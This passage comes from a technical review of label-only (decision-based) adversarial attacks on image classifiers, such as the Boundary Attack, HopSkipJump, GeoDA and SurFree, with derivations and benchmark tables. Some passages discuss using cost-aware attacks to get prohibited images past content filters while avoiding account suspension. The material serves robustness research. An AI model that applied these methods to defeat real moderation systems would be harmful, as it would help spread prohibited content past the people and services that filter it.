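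The attack adjusts the sideways step size δ according to the share of sideways steps that stay adversarial. It shrinks δ if that share is far below one half, because the steps are too long, and increases δ if the share is close to one half or higher. It adjusts the inward step size ε separately but in the same way, using the success rate of the inward steps. This resembles trust-region methods in optimisation, which rely on a simple local model only within a certain radius and adjust that radius according to how well the model predicts. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

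### Why about half of the sideways steps stay adversarial

If the current example lies on a flat boundary, about half of all short sideways steps stay adversarial. This is because a step is as likely to go in one direction as in the opposite one, and if one direction leads deeper into the adversarial region, the other leads out of it. If the boundary bends noticeably over the length of a step, opposite steps can land on the same side, and the fraction can move away from half. A shorter step may bring it back.

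In the two-pixel example, one complete step starts at (2, 1), which lies on the boundary. A sideways move of 0.2 along the circle around the original leads to about (1.90, 1.17) or about (2.08, 0.82). The first point has a sum of 10.4 and is adversarial, while the second has a sum of 9.5 and is not. From the first point, the search can move inward by up to 3.9% before it reaches the boundary, which reduces the distance to the original from 2.24 to 2.15.

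At the closest point, (1.2, 1.6), both sideways steps fail. The circle touches the boundary there and curves away from it on both sides, so each step ends at a sum of about 9.95. The rule of one half therefore does not hold near a minimum, even if the boundary is flat, unless δ is very small.

The same geometry gives a rough estimate of the speed in n dimensions. Let φ be the angle between the perturbation and the shortest path from the original to the flat boundary. After a sideways step of length δD, the room left for an inward step is approximately

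D(δ · z · tan φ / √n − δ²/2),

where z is a random number from a standard bell curve. The first term is the sideways progress into the adversarial region, and the second comes from the curvature of the sphere. The sideways step stays adversarial if the total is positive, which happens with probability Φ(−δ√n / (2 tan φ)). For an ImageNet photograph and an angle of 45°, this is 42% with δ = 0.001 but only 2.6% with δ = 0.01. At 10° it has fallen to about 14% even with δ = 0.001.

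If every successful proposal moved inward as far as the boundary allows, the best average gain would be about 0.2D tan²φ / n. Progress is fast while the perturbation points well away from the shortest path and stops as φ approaches zero. This agrees with Brendel and colleagues' observation that the permitted inward step depends on the angle of the boundary and must shrink as the search nears the original. When ε approaches zero, however, it shows only that random proposals have stopped helping. A better example may still exist in a direction they rarely take.

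### Distances compared with gradient attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and the Fast Gradient Sign Method, all of which use gradients. The Fast Gradient Sign Method computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the same amount in the direction that raises the network's loss. Foolbox's version searches for the smallest amount that causes a misclassification. The comparison used 1,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 for each of three ImageNet networks (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3).

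The table gives the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of input values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Network or dataset | Fast Gradient Sign | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| VGG-19 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
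| ResNet-50 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Inception-v3 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

These distances are squared, which exaggerates the differences in length. For ResNet-50, which takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the medians correspond to L2 distances of about 0.12 for the Boundary Attack, 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for Carlini–Wagner. The Boundary Attack's perturbations are 15% longer than DeepFool's and 33% shorter than Carlini–Wagner's. On MNIST they are 28% longer than Carlini–Wagner's, and on CIFAR-10 they are slightly shorter than those of any other attack in the table. Fast Gradient Sign uses the gradient to choose a direction but searches only along that one straight line, and its perturbations are about two to four times as long as the Boundary Attack's.

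Rauber and colleagues say the Boundary Attack's perturbations are as small as those of the best gradient attacks. The table fully supports this only for CIFAR-10, although the gap elsewhere is small for a method that uses only labels. The result against Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet needs some caution because Brendel and colleagues left all of that attack's settings at their defaults. Those defaults probably didn't suit the ImageNet networks, since DeepFool found smaller perturbations with far less computation.

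In the targeted setting, the Carlini–Wagner attack performed best on every dataset. The target was the next class in the list for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image and a random class for each ImageNet image.

| Network or dataset | Carlini–Wagner, targeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | Extra length of the Boundary Attack's perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 6.5 × 10⁻³ | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% |
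| VGG-19 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 32% |

On VGG-19, a targeted Boundary Attack perturbation was nearly six times as long as an untargeted one. An untargeted walk can pass from one wrong class into another if that brings it closer to the original, but a targeted walk must stay in the target class.

The attack also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defense that had appeared robust because it hid useful gradients. The Fast Gradient Sign Method failed completely on these networks. The Boundary Attack found perturbations 8% larger than on the ordinary network for MNIST and 52% larger for CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar and conclude that distillation doesn't significantly increase robustness. The sizes are similar for MNIST, but the 52% increase for CIFAR-10 is a real difference, unless the walk stopped farther from the minimum perturbation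 there.

Two commercial image-recognition models from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, were harder to attack. The attack used only the name that the service returned for each picture and succeeded if that name changed or disappeared. A few perturbations were as small as on the ImageNet networks, with squared distances of about 10⁻⁷ per value. Most had squared distances between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², a typical change of 3% to 10% of the pixel range, and some of these pictures had slightly visible noise. Brendel and colleagues show only five examples for each model, so the test demonstrates that the attack works on an unknown system but gives little evidence of how robust the system is.

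### The cost of 1.2 million queries

The random walk needs many queries because it uses little information about the model. Brendel and colleagues counted the forward passes (predictions) and backward passes (gradient calculations) needed for ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
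| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

The flat-boundary estimate is of the same order. With ideal step sizes, a walk on an ImageNet photograph would need about 110,000 proposals to come within twice the minimal distance, 650,000 to come within 10% and 1.5 million to come within 1%. For an MNIST digit, 3,400 proposals would be enough for 10%. The close agreement with 1.2 million is partly luck, because the real attack doesn't use ideal step sizes and makes a second query for every proposal whose sideways step succeeds. But the estimate helps explain why the attack needs so many queries. The number grows in proportion to the number of input values, and most of the queries go into the last small reductions in distance.

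The walk still needs far fewer queries with the inward step than with noise alone. A picture of random pixels has an average squared distance of at least 1/12 per value from any original, so reaching 10⁻⁷ requires shortening the perturbation by a factor of about 900 or more. That is roughly ten halvings at 120,000 queries each, compared with an optimistic estimate of more than 500,000 queries per halving for noise alone.

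An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted run, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved toward one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the picture showed a cat with no visible trace of the dog, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian. Later label-only methods need fewer queries because they estimate the boundary's direction instead of waiting for random steps to succeed.

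### Ten runs on one image

Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image to see how much the result depends on chance. The runs ended in essentially two different perturbations of similar length. They take this as evidence that the method is very stable across starting points.

The experiment shows that the decision boundary around this image has at least two places where the walk can settle, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. Different runs can also end with different perturbations of nearly the same length. One run on this image would therefore have given almost the same estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example as ten runs.

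However, agreement between runs doesn't prove that either perturbation is the smallest possible. If a third local minimum attracted one run in ten, there would be a 35% chance that all ten runs missed it, and hundreds of runs could miss a deep but narrow one. The runs also all start from random noise, so if the network gives most noise images the same few labels, they may explore only a small part of the adversarial region. And a single image can't show how common multiple minima are, or whether their lengths are usually similar.

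The walk doesn't always find the nearest adversarial example. DeepFool's median distance is lower than the Boundary Attack's on all three ImageNet networks, so DeepFool must have found a closer example for at least some of the images. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack has the lower median, so DeepFool missed closer examples too. Measuring how far either method's results are from the true minimum requires images for which that minimum is known exactly.

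## Estimating the boundary's direction from labels

The Boundary Attack discards every sideways step that restores the original label, although such a step is informative because the opposite direction probably leads deeper into the adversarial region. Later label-only methods use the labels from many such steps to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. If the boundary is flat, the shortest path from the original input to the adversarial region runs along the normal.

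### HopSkipJump step by step

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) presents a method that repeats four steps. Let D be the current distance from the original input and n the number of input values.

1. A binary search on the line between the current adversarial example and the original finds a point z that is adversarial but lies almost on the boundary.
2. The attack draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and queries the network at z + r·u_b for each of them. The probe length r is D/n.
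3. It averages the directions, reversing those that restored the original label:

   v = (1/B)(s₁u₁ + … + s_B u_B),

   where s_b is +1 if probe b is adversarial and −1 if it isn't.
4. It moves from z in the direction of v by D/√t, where t is the number of the iteration, and halves this step until the result is adversarial. The next iteration starts with a binary search back toward the original.

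The number of probes starts at 100 and grows in proportion to √t, where t is the iteration number. On an ImageNet photograph, 1,000 queries are enough for about five iterations and 20,000 for a little over forty.

In the two-pixel example, where an input is adversarial if 3a + 4b is at least 10, the first binary search ends at (2, 1). Suppose four short probes from there raise a, lower a, raise b and lower b. Only the two that raise a value stay adversarial. Reversing the other two and averaging all four gives the direction (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the true normal, (3, 4). A step of length 2.24 along (1, 1) leads to (3.58, 2.58), and the binary search back toward the original input ends at (1.70, 1.23). This iteration reduces the distance from 2.24 to 2.10, and the minimum possible is 2.00.

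The binary search has to be precise because the labels are uninformative if z lies much farther behind the boundary than r/√n, the distance a probe typically moves toward or away from it. Chen and colleagues therefore continue the search until the remaining gap is D/n^1.5, which takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image. Even then, up to about 84% of the probes can be adversarial. To reduce the random error this imbalance causes, they subtract the average label from each s_b before weighting the directions.

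They also prove that if the boundary is smooth and the attack uses exact gradients instead of estimates, the perturbation gradually lines up with the normal, which is the condition for a local minimum.

### The accuracy of 100 probes

For a flat boundary, the accuracy of the estimate follows from simple geometry. A random direction of length 1 has a component along the normal with an average size of √(2/(πn)). After the reversals, these components all have the same sign, so B of them add up to B√(2/(πn)). The other components point in random directions and mostly cancel out, leaving a total length of about √B. With k = 2B/(πn), the cosine between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about

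√(k/(1 + k)),

which is close to √k when k is small. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, analyse a more general estimator, and their result reduces to √k in this case.

| Input | Dimensions | Cosine with 100 probes | Probes for a cosine of 0.5 | Probes for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.27 | 410 | 5,300 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 0.14 | 1,600 | 21,000 |
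| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 0.02 | 79,000 | 1,000,000 |

An estimate with a cosine of 0.02 is almost at right angles to the true normal, but it is still far better than a random guess. On CIFAR-10, about 50 labelled probes give an estimate with a cosine of 0.1. It would take about 46 million random directions to have an even chance that at least one was that good.

Even a poor estimate helps at first because a random starting direction is usually worse, with a cosine of about 1/√n to the boundary's normal. From such a start, one HopSkipJump iteration with 100 probes shrinks the perturbation to about 16% of its previous size if the boundary is flat, whatever the number of dimensions. The perturbation falls from 55 times the minimum to 9 times for CIFAR-10, and from 388 times to 61 times for ImageNet. Later iterations gain less because the perturbation is already better aligned with the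 normal than a fresh estimate is, so the random error in v can make the perturbation larger unless the step is short.

The formula also explains why later methods search in fewer dimensions. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) draws its probes from a limited set of smooth, low-frequency image patterns. If such a set had 9,408 dimensions, one sixteenth of the full number for ImageNet, 100 probes would estimate the part of the normal inside it with a cosine of 0.08 instead of 0.02. The search can't find the rest of the normal, so the restriction helps only if the part inside makes up more than a quarter of the normal's length. A random set of the same size would contain about a quarter and bring no benefit, so low-frequency probes work better only if the boundary is unusually sensitive to smooth changes.

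Rahmati and colleagues describe a second shortcut for an attacker who has full access to another network. Adversarial perturbations for one network often work on another, so the attacker can compute the normal to the known network's boundary and draw more probes along that direction.

### Distances after a fixed number of queries

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with OPT, a method that searches over directions from the original input. They attacked a small convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST images, a 20-layer ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a 50-layer ResNet on 100 ImageNet images. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

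| Dataset | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 6.14 | 6.79 | 2.46 |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 5.45 | 3.76 | 1.67 |
| MNIST | 20,000 | 1.50 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
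| ImageNet | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

At small query budgets, HopSkipJump finds much smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack. On MNIST the two are almost level after 20,000 queries, so the direction estimate mainly saves queries there and doesn't make the final perturbation smaller. On ImageNet neither method has converged by then. HopSkipJump's median of 0.84 is still about eight times the 0.11 that DeepFool reached using gradients in Brendel and colleagues' test of a ResNet-50, although the images were different.

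Targeted attacks on ImageNet are much harder. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance was 10.95, compared with 40.92 for the Boundary Attack and 53.78 for OPT. Chen and colleagues suspect that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap the search in a bad local minimum.

They also claim that HopSkipJump comes close to the Carlini–Wagner attack. This is fair for CIFAR-10, where targeted HopSkipJump reached a distance similar to targeted Carlini–Wagner's average of 0.33 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. For ImageNet, they compare untargeted HopSkipJump with targeted Carlini–Wagner, which had the harder task, so that result is weak evidence of how close the label-only search came.

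### Treating the boundary as a plane

GeoDA estimates the normal in much the same way as HopSkipJump, but it doesn't add a step to the current perturbation as HopSkipJump does. It approximates the boundary by a plane through z, and the point on that plane nearest to the original input lies along the normal from the input. GeoDA therefore searches from the original input in the estimated direction until the label changes, and uses the new boundary point as the next z. For the L-infinity distance, it moves every input value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of that value's component in the estimate.

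If the boundary were flat and the estimate exact, one iteration would be enough. With an inexact estimate, the distance along the new line is the minimum divided by the cosine. With 100 probes in the full set of dimensions, that distance would be about 7 times the minimum on CIFAR-10 and 49 times on ImageNet. Since each iteration drops the previous direction, more iterations with equally few probes would not help on a flat boundary. The low-frequency restriction is therefore especially valuable for GeoDA, and the division of queries among iterations is important. Rahmati and colleagues derive an optimal division.

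Rahmati and colleagues also prove that GeoDA converges to the minimal L2 perturbation if the boundary's curvature is bounded. Even then, a separate piece of the boundary that belongs to another class can be nearer. The L2 search in the two-pixel example missed the closest point for this reason. An earlier method, qFool, also estimated the normal and treated the boundary as locally flat. Rahmati and colleagues regard it as a special case of GeoDA, limited to L2 distances and with settings chosen by rules of thumb.

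### Searching over directions

OPT and its successors don't estimate the normal explicitly. For each direction v from the original input x, they define

g(v) = the smallest distance r at which x + r·v is adversarial.

The closest adversarial example lies in the direction v where g(v), the distance to the decision boundary along v, is smallest. A binary search along v can measure g(v) using only the model's labels, so an attack can minimise g with ordinary numerical methods. OPT estimates how g changes by measuring it in slightly different directions, but each measurement requires its own binary search.

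Sign-OPT avoids most of these searches by checking only whether g rises or falls when v changes slightly, which takes a single query. If the point at the old distance along the new direction is adversarial, the boundary in that direction is no farther away. According to Liu and colleagues, the method typically tests 200 random changes, multiplies each by the sign of the resulting change in g, averages the results and moves v accordingly. The average is very similar to HopSkipJump's, except that all the test points lie at nearly the same distance from the original.

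RayS and ADBA search for small L-infinity perturbations, so their results can't be compared with the L2 distances above. Both assume that every input value changes by the same amount, so they search only for the signs. RayS starts with all signs positive. It flips the signs in each half of the image in turn, then in each quarter, and so on in smaller blocks, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. According to Liu and colleagues, RayS uses too many queries measuring the exact distance to the boundary for each candidate.

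ADBA compares two flips at a time by testing both candidate directions at the best distance so far. If only one is adversarial, ADBA keeps it, and if neither is, it keeps the old direction. If both are adversarial, ADBA reduces the distance step by step until only one is still adversarial or it reaches a limit of, for example, eight steps. The comparison doesn't require finding exactly where either candidate meets the boundary.

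Flipping whole blocks can hide useful changes. If half the pixels in a block should become brighter and the other half darker, the effects of a flip cancel out. In their own method, Liu and colleagues try to keep pixels that belong together in the same block. They take the first pattern of signs from the frequencies in the original image, which requires no queries.

### Triangles and arcs

A third family uses the positions of known points to choose a path. Triangle Attack draws a triangle between the original input, the current adversarial example and a candidate. The shorter side of a triangle lies opposite the smaller angle, so the candidate is closer to the original exactly when the angle at the current example is smaller than the angle at the candidate. The attack can choose angles that meet this condition, so it only needs queries to check whether each candidate is adversarial.

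SurFree does something similar with a circle. It draws a random direction perpendicular to the current perturbation, and the two span a plane in the input space. In this plane, it follows a semicircle whose diameter is the line from the original to the current adversarial example. If this line has length D, a point on the semicircle at angle α from the current perturbation lies at distance D cos α from the original, so every point after the start is closer to the original than the current adversarial example is. The semicircle starts at an adversarial point and ends at the original, so it must cross the boundary, and a binary search can find a crossing.

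If the boundary is flat and the current example lies on it, the semicircle crosses the boundary at the slice's nearest boundary point to the original. In the two-pixel example, the semicircle between (2, 1) and (0, 0) crosses at (1.2, 1.6), the best point on this boundary, so one search is enough. In n dimensions, the slice rarely contains the boundary's normal. When the perturbation is at 45° to the normal, a random slice shortens it by about D/(2n) on average. This gain shrinks as n grows, so SurFree also benefits from fewer dimensions.

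CGBA estimates the normal and uses it to choose the slice that contains the semicircle. The binary search then sets the length of the move, so the attack doesn't need HopSkipJump's step-size rule.

### Where the flat approximation misleads

The probes themselves are so short that the boundary usually looks flat to them. With r = D/n, Chen and colleagues' limit on the systematic error no longer depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between the average estimate and the true normal is at least

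1 − (9/8)(LD/G)²,

where G is the length of the gradient at the boundary point and L limits how fast the gradient changes from place to place. This is a strong guarantee when D is small, but an empty one when LD/G is larger than about 0.94. More probes reduce the random error and leave this systematic error as it is.

The larger problem is that the boundary may curve, so even the exact normal at one boundary point may not lead toward the nearest one. Suppose the original input is (0, 0) and the adversarial region is a disc of radius 1 around (0, 2). The closest adversarial point is (0, 1), at distance 1. Suppose also that a search has reached the boundary at (0.8, 1.4), at distance 1.61, where the normal points along (−0.8, 0.6). GeoDA would follow this direction from the original input and miss the disc. HopSkipJump would take its first step from the boundary point instead, land inside the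 disc and return to the boundary at distance 1.04. A search along a semicircle in the right direction would reach the boundary at distance 1.10.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that modern networks have narrow regions of sharp curvature where flat approximations "inevitably fail". They therefore favour CGBA's semicircle. Salmani and colleagues (2025) still assume a locally flat boundary but warn that this assumption may not hold for some models. A later section covers measurements of how curved real boundaries are.

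Some classifiers don't have a smooth boundary. Chen and colleagues attacked a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that first turned every MNIST pixel fully black or white. With the cut-off at 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. So the label-weighted average can work where no ordinary gradient exists. Cao and Gong's region-based vote was harder to attack because its random sampling can change the label of the same input from one query to the next. This made the binary search unstable, and Chen and colleagues had to make it much coarser. The attack still found adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 3 for 93% of the digits after 2,000 queries.

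All these methods depend on queries close to the boundary. Chen and colleagues suggest that a defender could limit such queries or return "unknown" for low-confidence inputs. A service could also look for long series of nearly identical queries. This last defence may be weaker than it sounds, since Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a system of this kind, detected none of their attacks.

### Unequal query costs

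Counting queries gives every answer the same weight. Salmani and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for an attacker trying to get a prohibited image past a content filter, because the attacker risks a penalty each time the filter still recognises the image. They give the example of X, where an account can publish 2,400 posts a day but faces suspension after about 5 to 10 violations. About half the queries in ordinary label-only attacks return the original label, so with a limit of ten violations the account would be suspended after roughly 20 posts.

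Earlier "stealthy" attacks avoided such answers at almost any price. Stealthy HopSkipJump made about a million harmless queries for every 100 that the filter flagged. Salmani and colleagues instead let a query cost c if it returns the original label and 1 otherwise, and try to keep the total cost low. They change two parts of existing attacks:

- The search along a path no longer tests the midpoint. It tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the adversarial end, so it risks an expensive answer less often. With c = 1 this is ordinary binary search.
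- The probes no longer surround the boundary point. The attack moves their centre away from the original, so that most of them stay adversarial, and gives more weight to the few that don't.

For a flat boundary, their formula gives the possible gain from the second change. With c = 1,000, the best shift leaves only about 0.4% of the probes with the original label. The same budget then allows about 100 times as many probes, and although each is much less informative, the cosine improves by a factor of about 2.4. With c = 2, the cosine improves by less than 3%.

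The experiments covered four attacks on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives median L2 distances for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a newer type of image network). If half the answers count extra against the query budgets, the budgets correspond to about 670, 10,000 and 500 ordinary queries.

| Attack | c = 2, budget 1,000 | c = 2, budget 15,000 | c = 1,000, budget 250,000 | c = 1,000, budget 250,000, adapted attack |
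|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 53.7 | 13.9 | 22.46 | 10.74 |
| SurFree | 9.3 | 2.5 | 16.12 | 6.35 |
| GeoDA | 14.2 | 2.4 | 9.83 | 4.35 |
| CGBA | 11.6 | 1.4 | 9.67 | 5.61 |

At the smallest budget with c = 2, SurFree comes closest, probably because it uses no queries to estimate the normal. With 15 times the budget, CGBA is clearly ahead. Its median of 1.4 corresponds to a typical change of about one brightness level out of 255 per input value. On the related network ViT-B/16, SurFree is again ahead of CGBA at the smallest budget and behind it at the larger one, where they reach 2.3 and 1.0.

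HopSkipJump's figures should be read with caution. The unmodified attack ignores costs, so it should be closer to the original after 670 queries than after 500, yet its median distance is more than twice as large after 670. With c = 2 and a budget of 15,000, shifting the probes reduced the median from 13.9 to 2.2, far more than a 3% better cosine can explain. The ordinary and shifted versions probably differed in some other way, such as how many dimensions they searched. The comparison of SurFree, GeoDA and CGBA is more convincing because all three used the same kind of low-frequency patterns.

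The adapted attacks also did better than Stealthy HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50, even when Salmani and colleagues counted only the expensive queries. At c = 1,000, the adaptations reduced the distances in the table by 42% to 61%, so what is counted can matter as much as which of two good attacks is used.

Khine and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions further. They use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, to turn the original image into a compressed code, and run CGBA's search on that code. After each change to the code, they rebuild the image and add only the difference between the new and old reconstructions to the original, so reconstruction errors mostly cancel out. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, they report perturbations six times smaller than those of the best earlier methods.

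They also claim that adding differences expands the search space from k dimensions, the size of the code, to as many as 2k. Their proof gives only an upper limit, and it covers differences between any two reconstructions. In an attack on one picture, the old reconstruction is fixed, so the possible perturbations have at most k dimensions. If the method finds smaller perturbations, this is more likely because the autoencoder's patterns suit the boundary's normal than because the method has more directions to choose from.

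## Following the boundary with gradients and certificates

A searcher with full access to the network can get the boundary's normal from one gradient calculation at a boundary point, rather than estimating it from labels. The main question is then how far to move along the boundary before calculating the gradient again.

### One step of the Brendel–Bethge attack

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) combined this gradient with the idea behind the Boundary Attack. Their method, usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack, also starts from an adversarial example that may be far from the original input and follows the boundary toward it, but it calculates the best step instead of trying random ones.

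Let x be the original input, z the current point and s the next step. The function adv(z) is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative in the adversarial region and zero on the boundary. A targeted search uses the target's score instead. If b is the gradient of adv at z, each step solves this problem:

minimise ‖z + s − x‖
subject to b·s = −adv(z),
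0 ≤ zᵢ + sᵢ ≤ 1 for every input value i,
and ‖s‖₂² ≤ r.

(The paper prints the first constraint without the minus sign, but the definition of adv requires it.) The first line is the distance between the new point and the original, in L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity. The constraints work as follows:

- The boundary constraint, b·s = −adv(z), puts the new point on the plane that approximates the boundary near z. Without it, the best step would lead straight toward the original and out of the adversarial region. If the previous step missed the boundary because it curves, this constraint also corrects the miss.
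- The pixel range applies inside the calculation. An attack that ignores the range and clips the result afterwards, as DeepFool does, can push the point off the plane again.
- The limit r keeps the step short enough for the plane to remain a good approximation. It applies to the step's squared L2 length, whichever distance the attack minimises, and it is the only setting that needs tuning.

In the two-pixel example, where an input is adversarial if 3a + 4b is at least 10, suppose the search is at (2, 1) and each step can be at most 0.5 long. The first step follows the boundary to (1.6, 1.3), and the second reaches the closest point, (1.2, 1.6). With a step limit of 1 or more, a single step would be enough.

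When the boundary is curved, a long step along its tangent line can end far from it. In the earlier example, the disc has radius 1 and center (0, 2), the original input is at (0, 0), and the search is now at the boundary point (0.8, 1.4). The point on the tangent line closest to the original is (−0.16, 0.12), which is only 0.2 from the original but 0.89 outside the disc. A step of length 0.3 in the same direction ends 0.04 outside the disc, and the boundary constraint can correct that in the next step.

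The attack can also start from another attack's output. In all their experiments, though, Brendel and colleagues started from the closest image to the original, in L2 distance, that the network classified differently. For targeted attacks, they used the closest image that the network assigned to the target class. They then found the boundary with a binary search of at most ten steps. The experiments therefore show how well the attack works from a distant start, but not how much it would shorten a perturbation that another strong attack had already made small.

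### L2 distances on six models

The tests used 1,000 validation images for each of six networks. Three were MNIST networks, one with adversarial training, one with a provable defence by Kolter and Wong, and one with defensive distillation. The fourth was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The fifth classified ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and was trained with logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. The sixth was an undefended ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

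The main competing attacks in L2 were Carlini–Wagner and DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm). DDN takes a gradient step and then resets the length of the perturbation, making it slightly shorter if the last point was adversarial and slightly longer if it wasn't. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
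| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet pictures, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the Brendel–Bethge perturbations were 28% shorter than DDN's, and Carlini–Wagner's were nearly three times as long. A test with Carlini–Wagner alone would have made this network look far more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10 the gain over DDN was about 1%, and on the distilled network there was none. The pattern was similar for targeted attacks, where the medians on the adversarially trained MNIST network were 4.79 for Carlini–Wagner, 2.22 for DDN and 1.70 for Brendel–Bethge.

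The new attack's L2 result of 0.13 on ResNet-50 is less impressive than it looks in the table. Brendel and colleagues left DeepFool out of the L2 comparison because they considered it much weaker, but in the 2017 tests of the Boundary Attack, DeepFool's median on a ResNet-50 was about 0.11 and the Boundary Attack's was about 0.12. The images may have been different, so the new attack isn't necessarily worse. Its clear advantage over the Boundary Attack on this undefended network is speed. It typically came close to its final L2 distance within 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred and the Boundary Attack had averaged 1.2 million.

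All the attacks in the comparison ran five times per image, with up to 96 combinations of settings. A single Brendel–Bethge run with one setting did 15–19% worse than the best result from five runs with eight settings each, and most of that loss came from running only once. So one run often stops at a point another run can improve on, even with exact gradients. The attack is easy to set up, though. Changing the step limit by a factor of 100 in either direction worsened the results by less than 15%, whereas changing Carlini–Wagner's learning rate by a factor of ten worsened its results by almost 50%.

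### The L0 results

When the same problem uses L0 as the distance, the goal is a step that returns as many input values as possible to their originals. The step limit matters more here. From (2, 1) in the two-pixel example, the search can reset b only by moving to (3.33, 0), a step of length 1.67. If the limit is below 1.67, no permitted step changes the L0 distance. But in a real picture, many values are already close to their originals, so even a short step can reset some of them.

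Brendel and colleagues give L0 distances as decimals that appear to be fractions of all input values, counting each colour channel separately. If so, nearly all of the attack's medians correspond to whole numbers of values. The table shows them for untargeted attacks. There is no L0 result for ResNet-50.

| Network | Input values | Saliency Map attack | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 784 | 179 | 56 |
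| MNIST, provable defence | 784 | 115 | 49 |
| MNIST, distillation | 784 | 65 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 3,072 | 107 | 7 |
| Small ImageNet pictures, logit pairing | 12,288 | 80 | 3 |

The Saliency Map attack changed between 2.4 and 27 times as many values as the Brendel–Bethge attack. SparseFool, a version of DeepFool that tries to change few pixels, has a median of 100% of the values for every network, which probably means it failed on most images. Requiring a particular target class made little difference on the adversarially trained MNIST network, where the Brendel–Bethge median rose from 56 to 70, but on the small ImageNet pictures the median rose from 3 to 141.

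These gains are large, but the baselines are weak because the comparison leaves out Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, later tried that attack and Brendel–Bethge on a small MNIST network before a larger study. They found both suitable and chose Brendel–Bethge because it took much less computation, so their choice is evidence of its speed more than its accuracy.

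### Shortening the perturbation after the label has changed

Several other gradient attacks of the time also shorten the perturbation after finding an adversarial example, but they differ in whether the search may leave the adversarial region.

*The LogBarrier attack.* Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack*, keep the search inside. They add noise to the original image until the network mislabels it, then use gradient descent to minimise

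‖z − x‖² − λ log(f_max(z) − f_c(z)),

where f_c is the output for the correct class and f_max is the highest output for any class. Well inside the adversarial region the logarithm has little effect, so the search moves almost straight toward the original. Near the boundary the lead of the wrong class approaches zero and the second term grows without limit, so the search turns and moves along the boundary. If a step still restores the original label, the attack goes halfway back to the last adversarial point, and repeats this until the label is wrong again.

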